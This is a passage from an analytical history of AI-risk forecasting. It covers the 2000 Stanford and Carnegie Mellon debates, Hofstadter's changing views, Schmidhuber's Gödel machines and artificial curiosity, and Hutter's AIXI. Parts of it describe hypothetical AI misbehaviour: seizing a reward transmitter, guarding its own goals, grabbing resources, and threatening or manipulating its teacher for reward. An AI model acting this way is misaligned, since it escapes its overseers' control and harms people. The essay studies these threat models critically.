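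The argument about secret work is serious for technologies that can be developed in a garage, but weaker for those that need chip factories or large data centres, which are hard to hide. Kurzweil's measures are also better suited to careless laboratories and terrorists than to machines that outwit their makers, and he did not say what a defence against a hostile superintelligence would look like. He and Joy disagreed less than it seemed, since Joy wanted to stop only what was "too dangerous" and Kurzweil objected to abandoning "broad areas", but neither said where the limit should be for AI.

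Dertouzos rejected relinquishment for a different reason. He argued that nobody can foresee what a technology will do. Engineers built the Arpanet, the forerunner of the Internet, to save money on computers, but it succeeded because it let people share information. The same lack of foresight, however, means that nobody can rule out disasters. Dertouzos also wanted to be "ready to stop, when danger is imminent", which requires the foresight he said people lack. In his rejoinder he conceded that there was no basis for saying whether machine intelligence would ever arrive, and he accepted Kurzweil's safeguards as partial remedies.

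The philosopher Max More called relinquishment unworkable and "ethically appalling" in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*. Gregory Stock, who directed a programme on medicine and technology at UCLA, thought only a worldwide totalitarian system could enforce it. Karin, the director of an American supercomputing partnership, disagreed with most of Joy's analysis but welcomed the essay. He thought engineers who left such questions to politicians and pundits would deserve what they got.

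Joy later sounded closer to Kurzweil. Danaylov (2010), in *Bill Joy At TED*, summed up one of Joy's talks as "We Can't Pick The Future But We Can Steer It". Pethokoukis, in *'Why the Future Doesn't Need Us,' a quarter century later*, called Joy's essay an example of how gloomy visions hold back progress, and noted that Joy's nanomachines remain fiction while AI has only recently become powerful enough to deserve the debate. He suggested, without direct evidence, that the essay may have helped steer America's nanotechnology programme away from self-replicating machines. If he is right, Joy got a little of the relinquishment he wanted, though not in AI.

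## What did the speakers disagree about at the Stanford and Carnegie Mellon meetings of 2000?

On 1 April 2000, Bill Joy defended his recent essay at a public symposium at Stanford University called "Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?". The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had invited him, Ray Kurzweil, Hans Moravec and five others. The speakers disagreed about how soon machines would match people and whether anyone should stop the research. At a conference at Carnegie Mellon that October, the roboticist Raj Reddy rejected the forecasts altogether because he thought nobody would pay for such machines.

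### Why Hofstadter called the Stanford symposium

Hofstadter was responding to Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and Moravec's *Robot*. Indiana University, where he taught, had already held a symposium on these books in March 1999, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Are Computers on a Pathway to Replace the Human Species?*. The computer pioneer Engelbart (2000) passed on the announcement of the Stanford meeting in *Hofstadter's Saturday, April 1st, Special*. The announcement's writer called the books' scenarios "often shocking" but insisted that they were "not the works of crackpots".

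An attendee's report, Ceptual Institute's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?* (2000), gives Hofstadter's version of the question as "Who will be 'we' in '93?", meaning 2093 or 2493. He wanted to know whether the machines that came after people would count as "us". Craig Kaplan, whose notes appear in Ceptual Institute's *Robo-Souls ... more* (2000), wrote that Hofstadter described two ways to destroy the planet. In the "High IQ" scenario, intelligent machines take over and perhaps eliminate humanity. In the "Low IQ" scenario, microscopic machines with no intelligence copy themselves until they consume the Earth.

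Between 700 and 800 people came, and many had to watch by video in a second room, which also filled up. The Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, called the event "the best debate on machine intelligence seen in academia in years" in *Controversial "Spiritual Robots" Debate now Online*. One of the speakers, Ralph Merkle, was associated with the institute.

Hofstadter admitted that he had stacked the panel, but people in the audience understood this differently. Csy, a user of the technology site Slashdot, wrote in *Summary Of Symposium On Spiritual Machines* that the panel had no "serious naysayers". Someone else thought that Hofstadter had left out opponents of technology. Linksvayer (2000) corrected this in *Re: Hofstadter Symposium*, writing that Hofstadter had left out people who believe that intelligence requires a biological brain, such as John Searle. The panel's agreement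 that machines could eventually be intelligent therefore doesn't show what AI researchers in general believed.

### Would faster computers be enough?

Kurzweil argued that exponential growth in computing was older than the microchip. When mechanical calculators reached their limits, vacuum tubes took over, followed by transistors and then integrated circuits, so he expected something new to replace chips too. He predicted that by 2050, $1,000 would buy as much computing power as all the human brains on Earth. With Moravec's estimate of 100 million MIPS for one brain and a population of 6 billion, that is

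$$6 \times 10^9 \times 10^8 = 6 \times 10^{17} \text{ MIPS}$$

Moravec's newest robots ran on about 1,000 MIPS. If $1,000 bought that much in 2000, computing power per dollar would have to double 49 times in 50 years. Moravec had measured about one doubling a year in the late 1990s, so this would only require the best recent rate to continue. At one doubling every 18 months, the 49 doublings would take until about 2074.

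Kurzweil expected engineers to scan the brain and copy its workings. Moravec preferred to start with robot vacuum cleaners and improve them step by step, but he also thought human-level machines were 30 or 40 years away.

John Holland, the University of Michigan computer scientist who invented genetic algorithms, expected intelligent machines eventually but not by 2100. According to csy, he said that "progress in software has not followed Moore's law", popularly understood as a doubling of computing power every 18 months. Linksvayer remembered him comparing AI with fusion power, which had made little progress in five decades despite billions in spending because the theory was not good enough.

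Holland used the board game Go to show how little faster hardware might achieve. Each point on a Go board is empty, black or white, so a board with $n$ lines in each direction has at most $3^{n^2}$ arrangements. Going from the standard 19 lines to 20 multiplies this number by

$$3^{400-361} = 3^{39} \approx 4 \times 10^{18}$$

That is about 62 doublings, so a program that had to examine every arrangement would need 93 years of Moore's law to handle one extra line.

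Holland was right that faster searching alone would not be enough to master Go. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. It examined only a tiny fraction of the possible positions, because its neural networks had learned to pick out promising moves and judge who was ahead, first from human games and then from self-play. But AlphaGo's designers did not have the strong theory that Holland thought necessary. Nobody could explain very well why such networks learn as much as they do. The designers had a general method of learning and a great deal of computing power, which is closer to what Moravec had said they would need.

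Kurzweil also claimed at Stanford that something like Moore's law applied to software. Linksvayer wrote that when Holland asked about this, Kurzweil mentioned only better tools for programmers. Holland asked Joy how much operating systems had improved in 30 years, and Joy could only answer that "the function of an operating system is fixed". Holland's criticism is still fair for much other software, but there is now better evidence for Kurzweil's claim, at least for AI. Between 2012 and 2019, the computing needed to train a program to recognise images with a given accuracy halved about every 16 months.

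Holland claimed more broadly that predictions 30 years ahead had always been wrong unless a strong theory supported them. Kurzweil had no such theory, yet his forecast of human-level machines by about 2030 looks good. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in September 2026 that AIs now outperform most people at most intellectual tasks "that are well-defined enough to judge" (*LLMs and self-referentiality*). One successful forecast does not make long-range forecasting reliable, and Kurzweil made many other predictions. But Holland's doubt that intelligent machines would arrive by 2100 was also a long-range forecast without a strong theory.

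John Koza based his view on experiments. He had invented genetic programming, which uses genetic algorithms to breed whole programs. To measure the effort involved, he used the "brain-second", the amount of computing a brain does in one second. Kaplan noted the calculation as $10^{12}$ neural connections, each taking about a thousandth of a second to process information:

$$10^{12} \times 10^{3} = 10^{15} \text{ operations per second}$$

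This is ten times Moravec's figure. The number of connections looks too low, since Hugo de Garis, for example, assumed $10^{15}$. But Koza's experimental result doesn't depend on the unit's accuracy. His programs began to match human work, for instance by reinventing patented circuits, once he gave them one to three brain-seconds of computing. Linksvayer, who admitted he was hazy about the details, recalled that one brain-second took months on an ordinary PC. That is about right, because a 100-MIPS computer needs 116 days to do $10^{15}$ operations.

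Koza concluded that evolving anything like a human mind would take vastly more computing. Kurzweil pointed out that a program only has to learn something once, because people can then copy the program. Both points have held up. Training a leading language model now takes about $10^{26}$ operations, or roughly 3,000 years of a brain's work by Koza's measure, and millions of people then use the same trained model.

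Someone asked Kurzweil and Moravec whether a computer from 2000 could run an intelligent program that people learned to write a century later. Both said it would lack the memory and speed. Linksvayer wondered why the program couldn't run very slowly. By Moravec's figures, a 1,000-MIPS computer with enough memory would need about 28 hours to do one second of a brain's thinking. So the program could run, but the machine would be too slow for anyone to have discovered how to write it by trial and error. Holland could therefore be right that researchers lacked ideas, and Moravec could also be right that they were waiting for hardware.

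### Stop the research or build defences?

Joy's proposal to give up the most dangerous research caused the sharper argument. Linksvayer believed he heard Joy put the chance of human extinction at 30% to 50%. Joy warned against the "democratization of evil", meaning that anyone could acquire the knowledge to kill on a huge scale. csy found the speech "extremely compelling" but could not work out what form Joy's restraint would take. The essay had the same weakness.

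Merkle, a computer scientist who worked on nanotechnology, argued against stopping research because people who do no research don't understand what they are talking about, bad people will get the technology anyway, and the technology can save lives. He wanted researchers to find out whether nanotechnology would favour attackers, as nuclear weapons do, or defenders, as castles did. He described a safer design in which tiny machines would wait for broadcast instructions instead of carrying a full set, so that they could not get out of control on their own. Linksvayer mostly agreed with Merkle but was not convinced by this design, since a machine that accepts broadcast instructions can also receive bad ones.

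According to csy, Joy then asked Merkle whether biological weapons favour the attacker or the defender, and Merkle replied, "I'm not sure." In the Ceptual Institute's report, the question Merkle could not answer was about nanotechnology. His uncertainty would be more reasonable if Joy had asked about nanotechnology, which had not yet been invented, than if he had asked about biological weapons, which already existed and which Merkle could have looked into.

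Another attendee, commenting under csy's summary, recalled that when Joy asked for a show of hands, about half the hall thought nanotechnology favoured attackers and about a third thought it favoured defenders. Merkle then asked who wanted more study, and over two-thirds raised their hands. If nobody voted both ways on Joy's question, at least half the hall had picked a side and still wanted more study. The vote for more study was therefore not much of a defeat for Joy, since people who fear that nanotechnology favours attackers have a good reason to want research on it.

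Moravec agreed with Joy that small groups could develop these technologies without rare materials. Unlike Joy, he concluded that this made the technologies practically impossible to stop, especially since companies that fell behind would lose business. He expected society to develop defenses against new threats, as animals evolved immune systems against disease. He thought an engineered plague might do considerable damage, but that perhaps a thousand times as many people would then work on a cure as had created the plague.

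This argument assumes that enough people survive the first attack to work on the cure. Holland saw this difficulty. He thought regulators and public discussion could manage the new dangers, as he believed they had after the Manhattan Project, but said the main thing was not to make "BIG, i.e. unrecoverable, mistakes", in Kaplan's version of his words. Trial and error is a terrible policy for anything that might kill everyone at the first error, even if it works well for house-cleaning robots. Koza sided with Joy, according to Linksvayer.

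Attendees disagreed even about the mood. Linksvayer wrote that the atmosphere "wasn't contentious at all". In the Ceptual Institute's report, Joy and Merkle clashed repeatedly, and Kurzweil read out a mock press release announcing that Joy had given up all hardware and software development. Half an hour later, Kurzweil conceded that completely unrestrained research was probably naive. Opinions of Joy may explain part of the difference between the accounts, since the Institute's writer sympathised with him and Linksvayer thought he was trying to scare people.

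Most of this argument was about microbes and tiny replicating machines. Merkle divided the dangers into accidents and deliberate misuse, and neither clearly covers a machine that pursues its own goals against its makers' wishes. Only the Ceptual Institute's report describes Joy as worrying that computers would have great power to process information but no values to guide them.

Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired*, discussed values and was optimistic. He took up Moravec's idea that robots are humanity's children and said in his talk that people should train them to be good citizens before letting them go (Kelly (2000), in *Spiritual Robots*). He answered the symposium's question with "no way". He thought machines would be like new species, which usually find new niches and rarely replace old ones. A calculator is better at arithmetic than anyone, yet nobody feels threatened by it. In a written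 version, The Technium's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?*, he added that he saw no reason why robots "would not find humans just as valuable" as humans find other creatures.

The idea that machines would stay in their own niches is not very reassuring, because people have driven many species to extinction without wanting their niches, by clearing forests or hunting. Kelly also predicted that technology would want to do whatever humans do, which makes it harder to see why machines would stay in separate niches. He did not explain how to train a machine to be a good citizen, or how to tell whether the training had worked before releasing it.

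### Carnegie Mellon: who would pay for it?

On 19 October 2000, Carnegie Mellon held a one-day conference to open a computer centre named after the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. The speakers discussed whether computers would help or hinder efforts to build a good world by 2050. Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligentsia* (2000) described most of them as "true believers" who differed mainly over whether superhuman machines would obey people or destroy them. Kurzweil predicted machines as intelligent as people by 2030. Joy asked in a recorded interview whether anyone should want such machines.

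Reddy, who had founded Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, said that none of Joy's, Kurzweil's or Moravec's predictions would come true. He explained, "I don't see that society is willing to invest billions of dollars" in robots that exceed human capabilities. This was a sensible guess in 2000, because the American military had spent about $1 billion on machine intelligence between 1983 and 1993 and fallen well short of its aims.

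Reddy's prediction about money has turned out to be wrong. In 2026, a few American technology companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year, largely on data centres for AI, and leading AI developers openly aim to surpass human abilities. Reddy seems to have imagined a single decision to pay for a superhuman robot. Society as a whole never had to agree to the spending, because investors paid for programs that were merely useful or promising, and each success persuaded them to pay for a larger one. Moravec had expected household robots to attract investment in this way, but chatbots did so first.

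Reddy was as confident as Kurzweil that hardware would keep improving, but he expected people to use it for other things. He predicted that a few petabytes of storage (a few million gigabytes), enough to record everything a person says and does in a lifetime, would eventually cost less than a pizza. The person's descendants could then question the recording, which he compared to a form of time travel.

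Joy's friend David Gelernter, of Yale, doubted that faster hardware would produce a mind. He argued that one person's mind cannot run on another person's brain the way software can run on different computers. He thought a machine would have to reproduce the full range of human mental life, including emotions and dreams, and that nobody would get a computer to think before getting it "to hallucinate". Modern AI systems do much of what people once thought required thinking, and they didn't need dreams to do it. Gelernter could still say that this isn't really thinking, but then he would no longer be arguing about what machines will be able to do.

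Simon had predicted in 1965 that by 1985 machines would be able to do any work a person can do. At the conference he said that the task was to make the future rather than predict it, and that the villain was more often a human being than a misbehaving computer. He expected robots to beat people at football one day, but this didn't worry him because people had kept playing chess after Deep Blue. This is a good answer for games, which people play for their own sake, but it doesn't help someone whose employer only wants the work done. It also gives no reason to think the villain will always be human.

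### How Hofstadter changed his mind

Hofstadter's own forecasts changed a great deal. In a 2023 interview, transcribed in *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, he recalled learning around 1960 that computers were so rigid that a single typing error could ruin a program. He concluded that AI was possible in principle but hundreds of years away, so he didn't worry about it.

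Hofstadter's confidence seems to have weakened well before 2023. In about 1993, he wrote an essay called "Who will be we, in 2493?", and a few years later he changed the year to 2093, as he told the journalist John Horgan (Horgan (2025), in *Hofstadter on Strange Loops, Beauty, Free Will, AI, God, Utopia and Gaza*). By then he had heard the music of David Cope's program EMI, which could imitate Chopin well enough to fool members of a music faculty. At Stanford, he cited Cope's work as an example of AI's progress, and in 2014 he told engineers at Google that EMI had terrified him because it threatened what he most valued in humanity.

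Hofstadter said he had heard nothing at the symposium like the new theory he was looking for, according to the Ceptual Institute's report. In his essay "Moore's Law, Artificial Evolution, and the Fate of Humanity", published in *Perspectives on Adaptation in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2005), he wrote that the claim that humanity was about to produce its own successors sounded sensational but was still worth examining. In a 2008 interview, he said that he preferred a world where computers were "still very very stupid", and that the future Kurzweil predicted "certainly would spell the end of human life" (Slashdot's *Douglas Hofstadter Looks At the Future*).

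By 2023, Hofstadter had mainly changed his view of how much time was left. He listed successes that had weakened his beliefs, including Deep Blue, Go programs, translation and finally systems that could answer difficult questions. He now thought machines might eclipse humanity in five years, or twenty, or at some time he could not guess. He said he thought about it every day and found it terrifying. Machines could conceivably destroy people, but he would also hate to see humans become as insignificant beside them as cockroaches are beside humans. He could imagine accepting such successors if the change took hundreds of years. He also had a more immediate worry that GPT-4 might undermine people's hold on truth, according to The Decoder's *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the nature of truth*.

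Hofstadter was also surprised by how the new systems worked. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), he had connected the mind with "strange loops", in which a system comes to represent and refer to itself. But signals pass through a language model's network in only one direction, and he would never have expected deep thinking from that. There is a loop of a kind, because each word the model produces becomes input for the next. Aaronson, who had learned from Hofstadter's book to expect self-reference to be the secret of intelligence, does not count this loop as self-reference. He argues that engineers never had to build self-reference in, and that the models' ability to discuss themselves emerged as a by-product.

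Hofstadter's fear is better evidence of how badly an expert can misjudge the time available than an independent argument that AI will be dangerous, since he doesn't explain why the machines would turn on people. In June 2025, he compared humanity to a driver who speeds up as the fog thickens, and told Horgan he wondered whether to change the year in his essay's title again, to 2033.

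## Did Jürgen Schmidhuber think superhuman AI was dangerous?

Jürgen Schmidhuber expected machines to overtake people around 2040. He looked forward to that prospect, which Douglas Hofstadter came to dread. Schmidhuber thought nobody could ensure that every such machine would be friendly, but he expected little serious conflict with people.

In 1995, Schmidhuber became director of IDSIA, a small AI laboratory in Lugano, Switzerland. Business Week ranked it among the world's ten best, according to his profile on the lecture site VideoLectures. He said he planned to "build an optimal scientist, then retire".

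### Neural networks and ideal agents at IDSIA

Much of IDSIA's practical work was on recurrent neural networks, whose feedback connections let them remember earlier inputs. Such a network learns by sending an error signal back through its earlier steps and adjusting its connections. In early versions, the signal usually faded along the way. If each step multiplied it by 0.9, only about 0.003% would be left after 100 steps. In 1997 Sepp Hochreiter and Schmidhuber published Long Short-Term Memory (LSTM), a network with memory cells that carry the signal back over long gaps. Schmidhuber's 2006 paper *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* describes an LSTM network that learned a pattern of equal runs of a, b and c from examples with at most ten of each letter, and could then follow the pattern up to 1,000 of each.

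IDSIA also worked on the theory of optimal agents. Marcus Hutter developed his ideal agent there, partly funded by Schmidhuber's Swiss research grant. Schmidhuber thought this theory had finally made AI "a real formal science". He admitted that the optimal methods were not yet practical and that the networks used in practice fell short of optimal.

### How a Gödel machine rewrites itself

In *Gödel Machines* (2003), Schmidhuber described a program that can change any part of its own code once it has proved that the change is worth making. He named it after Kurt Gödel, the logician who showed how a formula can refer to itself.

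The program has two parts. A problem solver, which can be any ordinary learning program, acts on the world, while a proof searcher looks for improvements. The searcher starts from axioms that describe the hardware, the program's own initial code, whatever the designers know about the environment, and the utility function. A typical utility function is the total reward the machine can expect from now, time $t$, until the end of its life, time $T$:

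$$u = E\left[\sum_{\tau=t}^{T} r(\tau)\right]$$

The machine then works as follows:

1. The searcher generates possible rewrites, each paired with an attempted proof.
2. It continues until it proves that $u(\text{rewrite now}) > u(\text{keep searching})$.
3. The machine runs the rewrite, which may replace the problem solver, the proof searcher or both.

The searcher doesn't have to calculate either side exactly. If a rewrite doubles the speed of a routine that the machine uses constantly, it will almost certainly save more time than the moment it takes to install.

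The right-hand side includes the value of everything the searcher might find later. If waiting for a better rewrite had higher expected utility, the proof would fail, so the machine does not settle for the first small gain. Schmidhuber therefore called its rewrites "globally optimal". The proof must also account for later rewrites, which prevents the machine from accepting a change that it expects to lead to ruinous ones.

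These guarantees depend on the axioms. Schmidhuber's theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, but consistent axioms can still be false. A machine with a wrong description of the world could prove that a disastrous rewrite was excellent. The machine also has to pass up any improvement that it cannot prove is beneficial, and Gödel's results imply that such improvements may exist.

Nobody had built a practical Gödel machine by 2006. In earlier experiments, Schmidhuber's group had used a cruder program that tried changes to itself and undid those that did not lead to faster reward. Today's AI developers also rely on tests rather than such proofs, so they can learn little about their own systems from Schmidhuber's theorem.

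### A guarantee for any goal, good or bad

A Gödel machine can rewrite even its utility function, but only if it can prove that the new one is better by the old one's standards. This rule protects the original goal whether it is good or bad. Steve Omohundro later argued that capable agents in general would tend to protect their goals.

One of Schmidhuber's sample axioms shows how a goal could be bad without anyone intending it. It adds 3 to the total reward whenever two particular input bits are 11. Suppose the designers send that signal each time a robot cleans a room. The axiom does not mention rooms, so if the machine can prove that seizing the transmitter would produce more 11s than cleaning, it will do so. Schmidhuber noticed a milder version of this problem. If a machine gets the most reward by repeating one "pleasure center-activating action" forever, it may delete most of its software,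 including the proof searcher. He dismissed such environments as "uninteresting".

He also saw that a Gödel machine might try to prolong its life and acquire resources. One of his examples is a robot that earns reward for staying alive and so has to hunt for petrol. Another is a machine with a 100-year life that spends ten years building itself faster hardware "by exploiting the physical resources of its environment". Even if it earns nothing in those ten years, its total reward increases as long as the new hardware raises its rate of reward by more than a ninth. The calculation leaves out anyone else's need for the resources, unless the designers include that need in the utility function. Schmidhuber presented the example as a strength of the machine and did not discuss the danger.

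### Artificial curiosity

Schmidhuber's hopes for how machines would treat people drew on a different theory, about what makes something interesting. A curious machine records what it observes and tries to compress the record. Its reward is the number of bits that learning saves:

$$r = L_{\text{before}} - L_{\text{after}}$$

If the machine discovers a pattern that shrinks a record from 1,000 bits to 700, its reward is 300. It gets no reward for a pattern it has already learned, or for pure noise, which nobody can compress. The machine therefore looks for patterns it hasn't learned yet but can. In *When creative machines overtake man*, a talk he gave in Lausanne, Schmidhuber (2012) used the theory to explain why physicists enjoy finding new laws and why people laugh at an unexpected punch line.

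Schmidhuber said that such machines "invent their own self-generated tasks", so he accepted the autonomy claim and was trying to make it true. The machines would still choose those tasks to earn a reward that people had defined. This puts them somewhere between a machine that creates its own purpose and one that pursues a human instruction in unexpected ways.

### Why 2040?

In *New Millennium AI*, Schmidhuber observed that breakthroughs in computing seemed to come twice as fast each time. The first mechanical calculator dates from 1623. Charles Babbage designed a programmable computer about two centuries later, Gödel, Turing and the engineer Konrad Zuse laid the foundations of modern computing about a century after that, and the World Wide Web followed in 1990, after another half-century. If the next gap is 25 years and the gaps keep halving, the remaining ones add up to

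$$25 + 12.5 + 6.25 + \dots = 50 \text{ years}$$

and the series ends in 2040. Schmidhuber called this date Omega, a term he took from the priest and palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin.

He then extended the pattern back 40,000 years. Counting in lifetimes of 80 years, he placed the spread of modern humans from Africa 512 lifetimes before Omega, the bow and arrow 256 lifetimes before, agriculture 128, and so on to personal computers and the Web at half a lifetime. This list gave 2020 as the next date, although the computing series had given 2015. In his 2012 talk he divided the intervals by four instead of two, which removed the bow and arrow and the invention of writing and moved the next date to 2030. History has so many important events that a forecaster can find some to fit either ratio.

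Schmidhuber made much the same criticism himself. He warned that he might have picked the patterns that suited him, because he was born in 1963 and wanted to see Omega. He imagined a historian in 1525 who noticed printing in about 1444, Columbus 48 years later and the Reformation 24 years after that, and concluded that history would converge in about 1540. He suggested that people may simply remember recent events in more detail. Schmidhuber (2012) raised the same doubt in an update of the paper.

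Without the historical pattern, his forecast depends on faster hardware and better learning programs. He expected computing power per Swiss franc to grow 100 to 1,000 times per decade, and he thought IDSIA's results showed that software would keep up. His date looks reasonable in 2026 because of large neural networks trained on data, which draw much more on the practical half of IDSIA's work than on the Gödel machine.

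Schmidhuber himself gave the theory more credit. In 2012 he replied to an article by the philosopher David Chalmers on the intelligence explosion and how people might handle it. His reply, *Philosophers & futurists, catch up*, argued that work on self-improving AI was much further along than many philosophers and futurists knew. In Alexander Kruel's *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, he rated the chance that an AI would go from human level or below to far above it within hours or days as "high for the next few decades". His main reason was that some of IDSIA's own work seemed "to be almost there". This was a large claim, because the design had no practical implementation and a proof that a self-improving machine is possible doesn't show that anyone is close to building one.

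### Why he expected little conflict

Kruel also asked for the probability that badly made AI would wipe out humanity. Schmidhuber answered, "Low for the next few months." He gave no figure for any later period, but guessed that AI's risks were less predictable than those of technologies such as nanotechnology.

Schmidhuber's longer answer was more worrying than the joke. He expected that somebody would eventually publish working code for a self-improving AI and that many users would give it goals that conflicted with human ones. The goals that best helped their machines multiply would then prevail. One reader was shocked that he did not draw the obvious conclusion that anyone who discovers how to build such an AI should keep the method secret.

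Schmidhuber was optimistic mainly because he thought intelligent machines would find people interesting. According to *Taking the AI's Perspective*, part of the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he argued that AI would by default be fascinated by humanity and protective of it. People make science and art, which are full of patterns for a curious machine to discover.

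Yudkowsky raised an objection with Schmidhuber after a talk at the 2009 Singularity Summit. He argued that a machine seeking simple explanations could build devices that each turn a short random number, the seed, into a long output with no apparent pattern, and then reveal the seed. If a 100-bit seed produces a million bits, revealing it shortens the description of the output by almost a million bits at once. The machine could run huge numbers of these devices without needing people.

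Schmidhuber's theory allows a partial answer. The machine is rewarded for learning, so it should get bored with a kind of device it already understands. But it could go on to invent other puzzles, or study mathematics, which has plenty of patterns. People would have to be a better source of discoveries than anything else the machine could do with the same energy and materials, and Schmidhuber gave little reason to think they would be.

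The theory also implies that machines will get bored with people. Schmidhuber accepted this in a 2018 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, *Juergen Schmidhuber*. He said that AIs would at first be fascinated by life, but would lose interest once they understood it and would find other AIs more interesting. Even while the interest lasts, it might not be pleasant for people, just as biologists' interest in mice leads them to experiment on mice.

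The curiosity argument applies only to curious machines, but Schmidhuber expected users to build machines with all sorts of goals. Suppose curious machines use a little of their resources to look after people and multiply by 9% a year, while machines that do less for people multiply by 10%. If the two groups start out equal, the second will outnumber the first by about 96 to 1 after 500 years. The curious machines need not die out if there is room for both, but people would depend on a shrinking minority of machines to look after them.

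Schmidhuber's second reason was that machines would have somewhere else to go. In Lausanne he predicted that a robot civilisation would spread through the solar system and beyond, since space is "hostile to humans but nice to robots". But the robots would have to start on Earth, where the mines, factories and power stations are, and they could do a great deal of damage before they left, even though most of the solar system's matter and energy is elsewhere. Hans Moravec also predicted that robots would move into space, but he thought they might eventually eat the people who stayed behind.

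Schmidhuber ended the talk by advising his audience not to think in terms of "us" against "them", but to see humanity as a stepping stone towards greater complexity and "be content with that little role in the grand scheme of things". This advice is about how to feel, and it would apply equally well if the machines killed everyone.

### What others made of the forecasts

Schmidhuber told Kruel that some AI researchers were interested in the risks but most did not think they were relevant yet. His forecasts were less well received than his neural networks, which were winning international competitions. In 2011 his team won a traffic sign recognition contest in which, he said, humans came second.

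Weird Things' *new name, new accent, same old singularity…* (2012), a sceptical blog post about the Lausanne talk, called Schmidhuber "a serious, well published AI researcher" but argued that he would mainly convince people who did not know how scientists already used computers. One reader of Kruel's interview, who sometimes used the word "Schmidhubristic" with other AI people, considered Schmidhuber smart but thought that remarks like the one about IDSIA's work made others take him less seriously. Another reader suspected that Schmidhuber fully understood the limits of his theory and liked to present it "in its sexiest light".

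Academics did engage with him. Eden, Moor and colleagues printed his updated forecast in their 2012 collection, *Singularity Hypotheses*, with one reply by the philosopher Aaron Sloman and another by Selmer Bringsjord and two co-authors. Bringsjord's group also contributed an essay, "Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic" ("fideistic" means based on faith). The editors put Schmidhuber's chapter in the part about whether superintelligence was coming, and Omohundro's and Yudkowsky's in the next part, on concerns about it.

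### His position since then

Schmidhuber's views have changed little. In 2017 he still expected machines to become smarter than people within two decades, and he told Koshy (2017), in *AIs won’t really rule us, they will be very interested in us*, that fears of job losses were unfounded. In remarks collected in organism.earth's *All quotes from Jürgen Schmidhuber’s*, he compared the rise of AI to the origin of life and predicted that AIs would spread across the visible universe, where humans "won't be able to follow".

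In the nearer future, he expects AI to become cheap and widely available. In *Interview with Jürgen Schmidhuber*, online by May 2025, he predicted that a data centre worth $500 billion would be worth $50 billion in five years and $5 billion in ten. Everyone would then own powerful open-source AI, so a few big companies could not control it. This would reduce the danger that a handful of people use AI to dominate everyone else, but it would also create the situation he described to Kruel in 2011, with many users giving powerful machines whatever goals they like.

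## Why did Shane Legg rank AI as the century's greatest risk?

Shane Legg wrote his doctoral thesis at IDSIA with Jürgen Schmidhuber on the examining committee, but he was more worried about AI than Schmidhuber was. In 2011 he called AI "my number 1 risk for this century". He thought machines as capable as people would probably arrive within a few decades and could be extremely intelligent without caring about people.

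According to TIME, Legg was a software engineer when he read Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and concluded that human-level machines had a 50% chance of arriving by 2028. In 2002 he came up with the phrase "artificial general intelligence", unaware that the physicist Mark Gubrud had used it in 1997. The next year he went back to university to study AI, with Marcus Hutter as his supervisor. His view of the goals such machines might have fits the theory he worked on there.

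### Hutter's ideal agent

Hutter wanted to define the best possible learner for a world it knows nothing about. His agent, AIXI, acts, receives an observation and a reward, and acts again. Before each action it considers every computer program that could have produced what it has seen so far. It gives short programs more weight than long ones, in line with Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations are better. Then it picks the action with the highest expected total reward over the rest of its life. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, wrote the rule in one line, which is easier to follow in two parts:

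$$w(x_{1:m} \mid a_{1:m}) = \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:m})\,=\,x_{1:m}} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

$$\text{next action} = \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{x_k}\max_{a_{k+1}}\sum_{x_{k+1}}\dots\max_{a_m}\sum_{x_m}\Big(\sum_{i=k}^{m} r_i\Big)\,w(x_{1:m} \mid a_{1:m})$$

Here $a_{1:m}$ is the agent's actions from step 1 to the last step, $m$, and $x_{1:m}$ is the observations and rewards it receives in return, with $r$ the reward at each step. Each $q$ is a program that might describe the world, $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits, and $U$ is the computer that runs it. The first line adds up the weights of all the programs that would produce a particular series of observations and rewards in response to those actions. In the second line, the large bracket is the total reward from the present step, $k$, to the last one. The alternating sums and maximums mean that AIXI averages over everything it might see next and assumes it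 will choose its best action each time.

Suppose AIXI has one pull left on a machine with two levers, and only two programs fit its experience. A 3-bit program gives a reward of 1 for the left lever and nothing for the right, and a 5-bit program reverses these rewards. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, so AIXI calculates an 80% chance that the left lever will give the reward and pulls it. If it had more pulls and the left lever gave nothing, it would drop the shorter program and switch to the right lever.

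Nobody can build AIXI, because no general method can determine which programs will ever produce an output. But Hutter and his colleagues built a rough approximation, which learned tic-tac-toe, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules.

Hutter also imagined an AIXI robot moving freely in society, with a reward that depended partly on its battery and partly on a teacher. He expected it to learn from the teacher and improve itself, but he listed the possibility that it would "manipulate or threaten" the teacher to get more reward. He asked whether such agents would be friendly or psychopathic, and thought researchers had to study some of these questions rigorously before anyone risked the experiment. The worry follows from the formula, which contains the reward but not the teacher's wishes. Other theorists soon proved results about agents that tamper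 with their reward.

### A score for any agent

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, used the same ingredients to measure intelligence. They collected definitions from psychologists and AI researchers and boiled them down to an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula for this is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent and $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward the agent can expect in environment $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight.

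Take just two environments, with complexities of 3 and 5 bits. Agent A scores 0.9 in the simple one and 0.1 in the complex one, while agent B scores 0.5 and 0.9:

$$\Upsilon(A) = \frac{0.9}{8} + \frac{0.1}{32} \approx 0.116 \qquad \Upsilon(B) = \frac{0.5}{8} + \frac{0.9}{32} \approx 0.091$$

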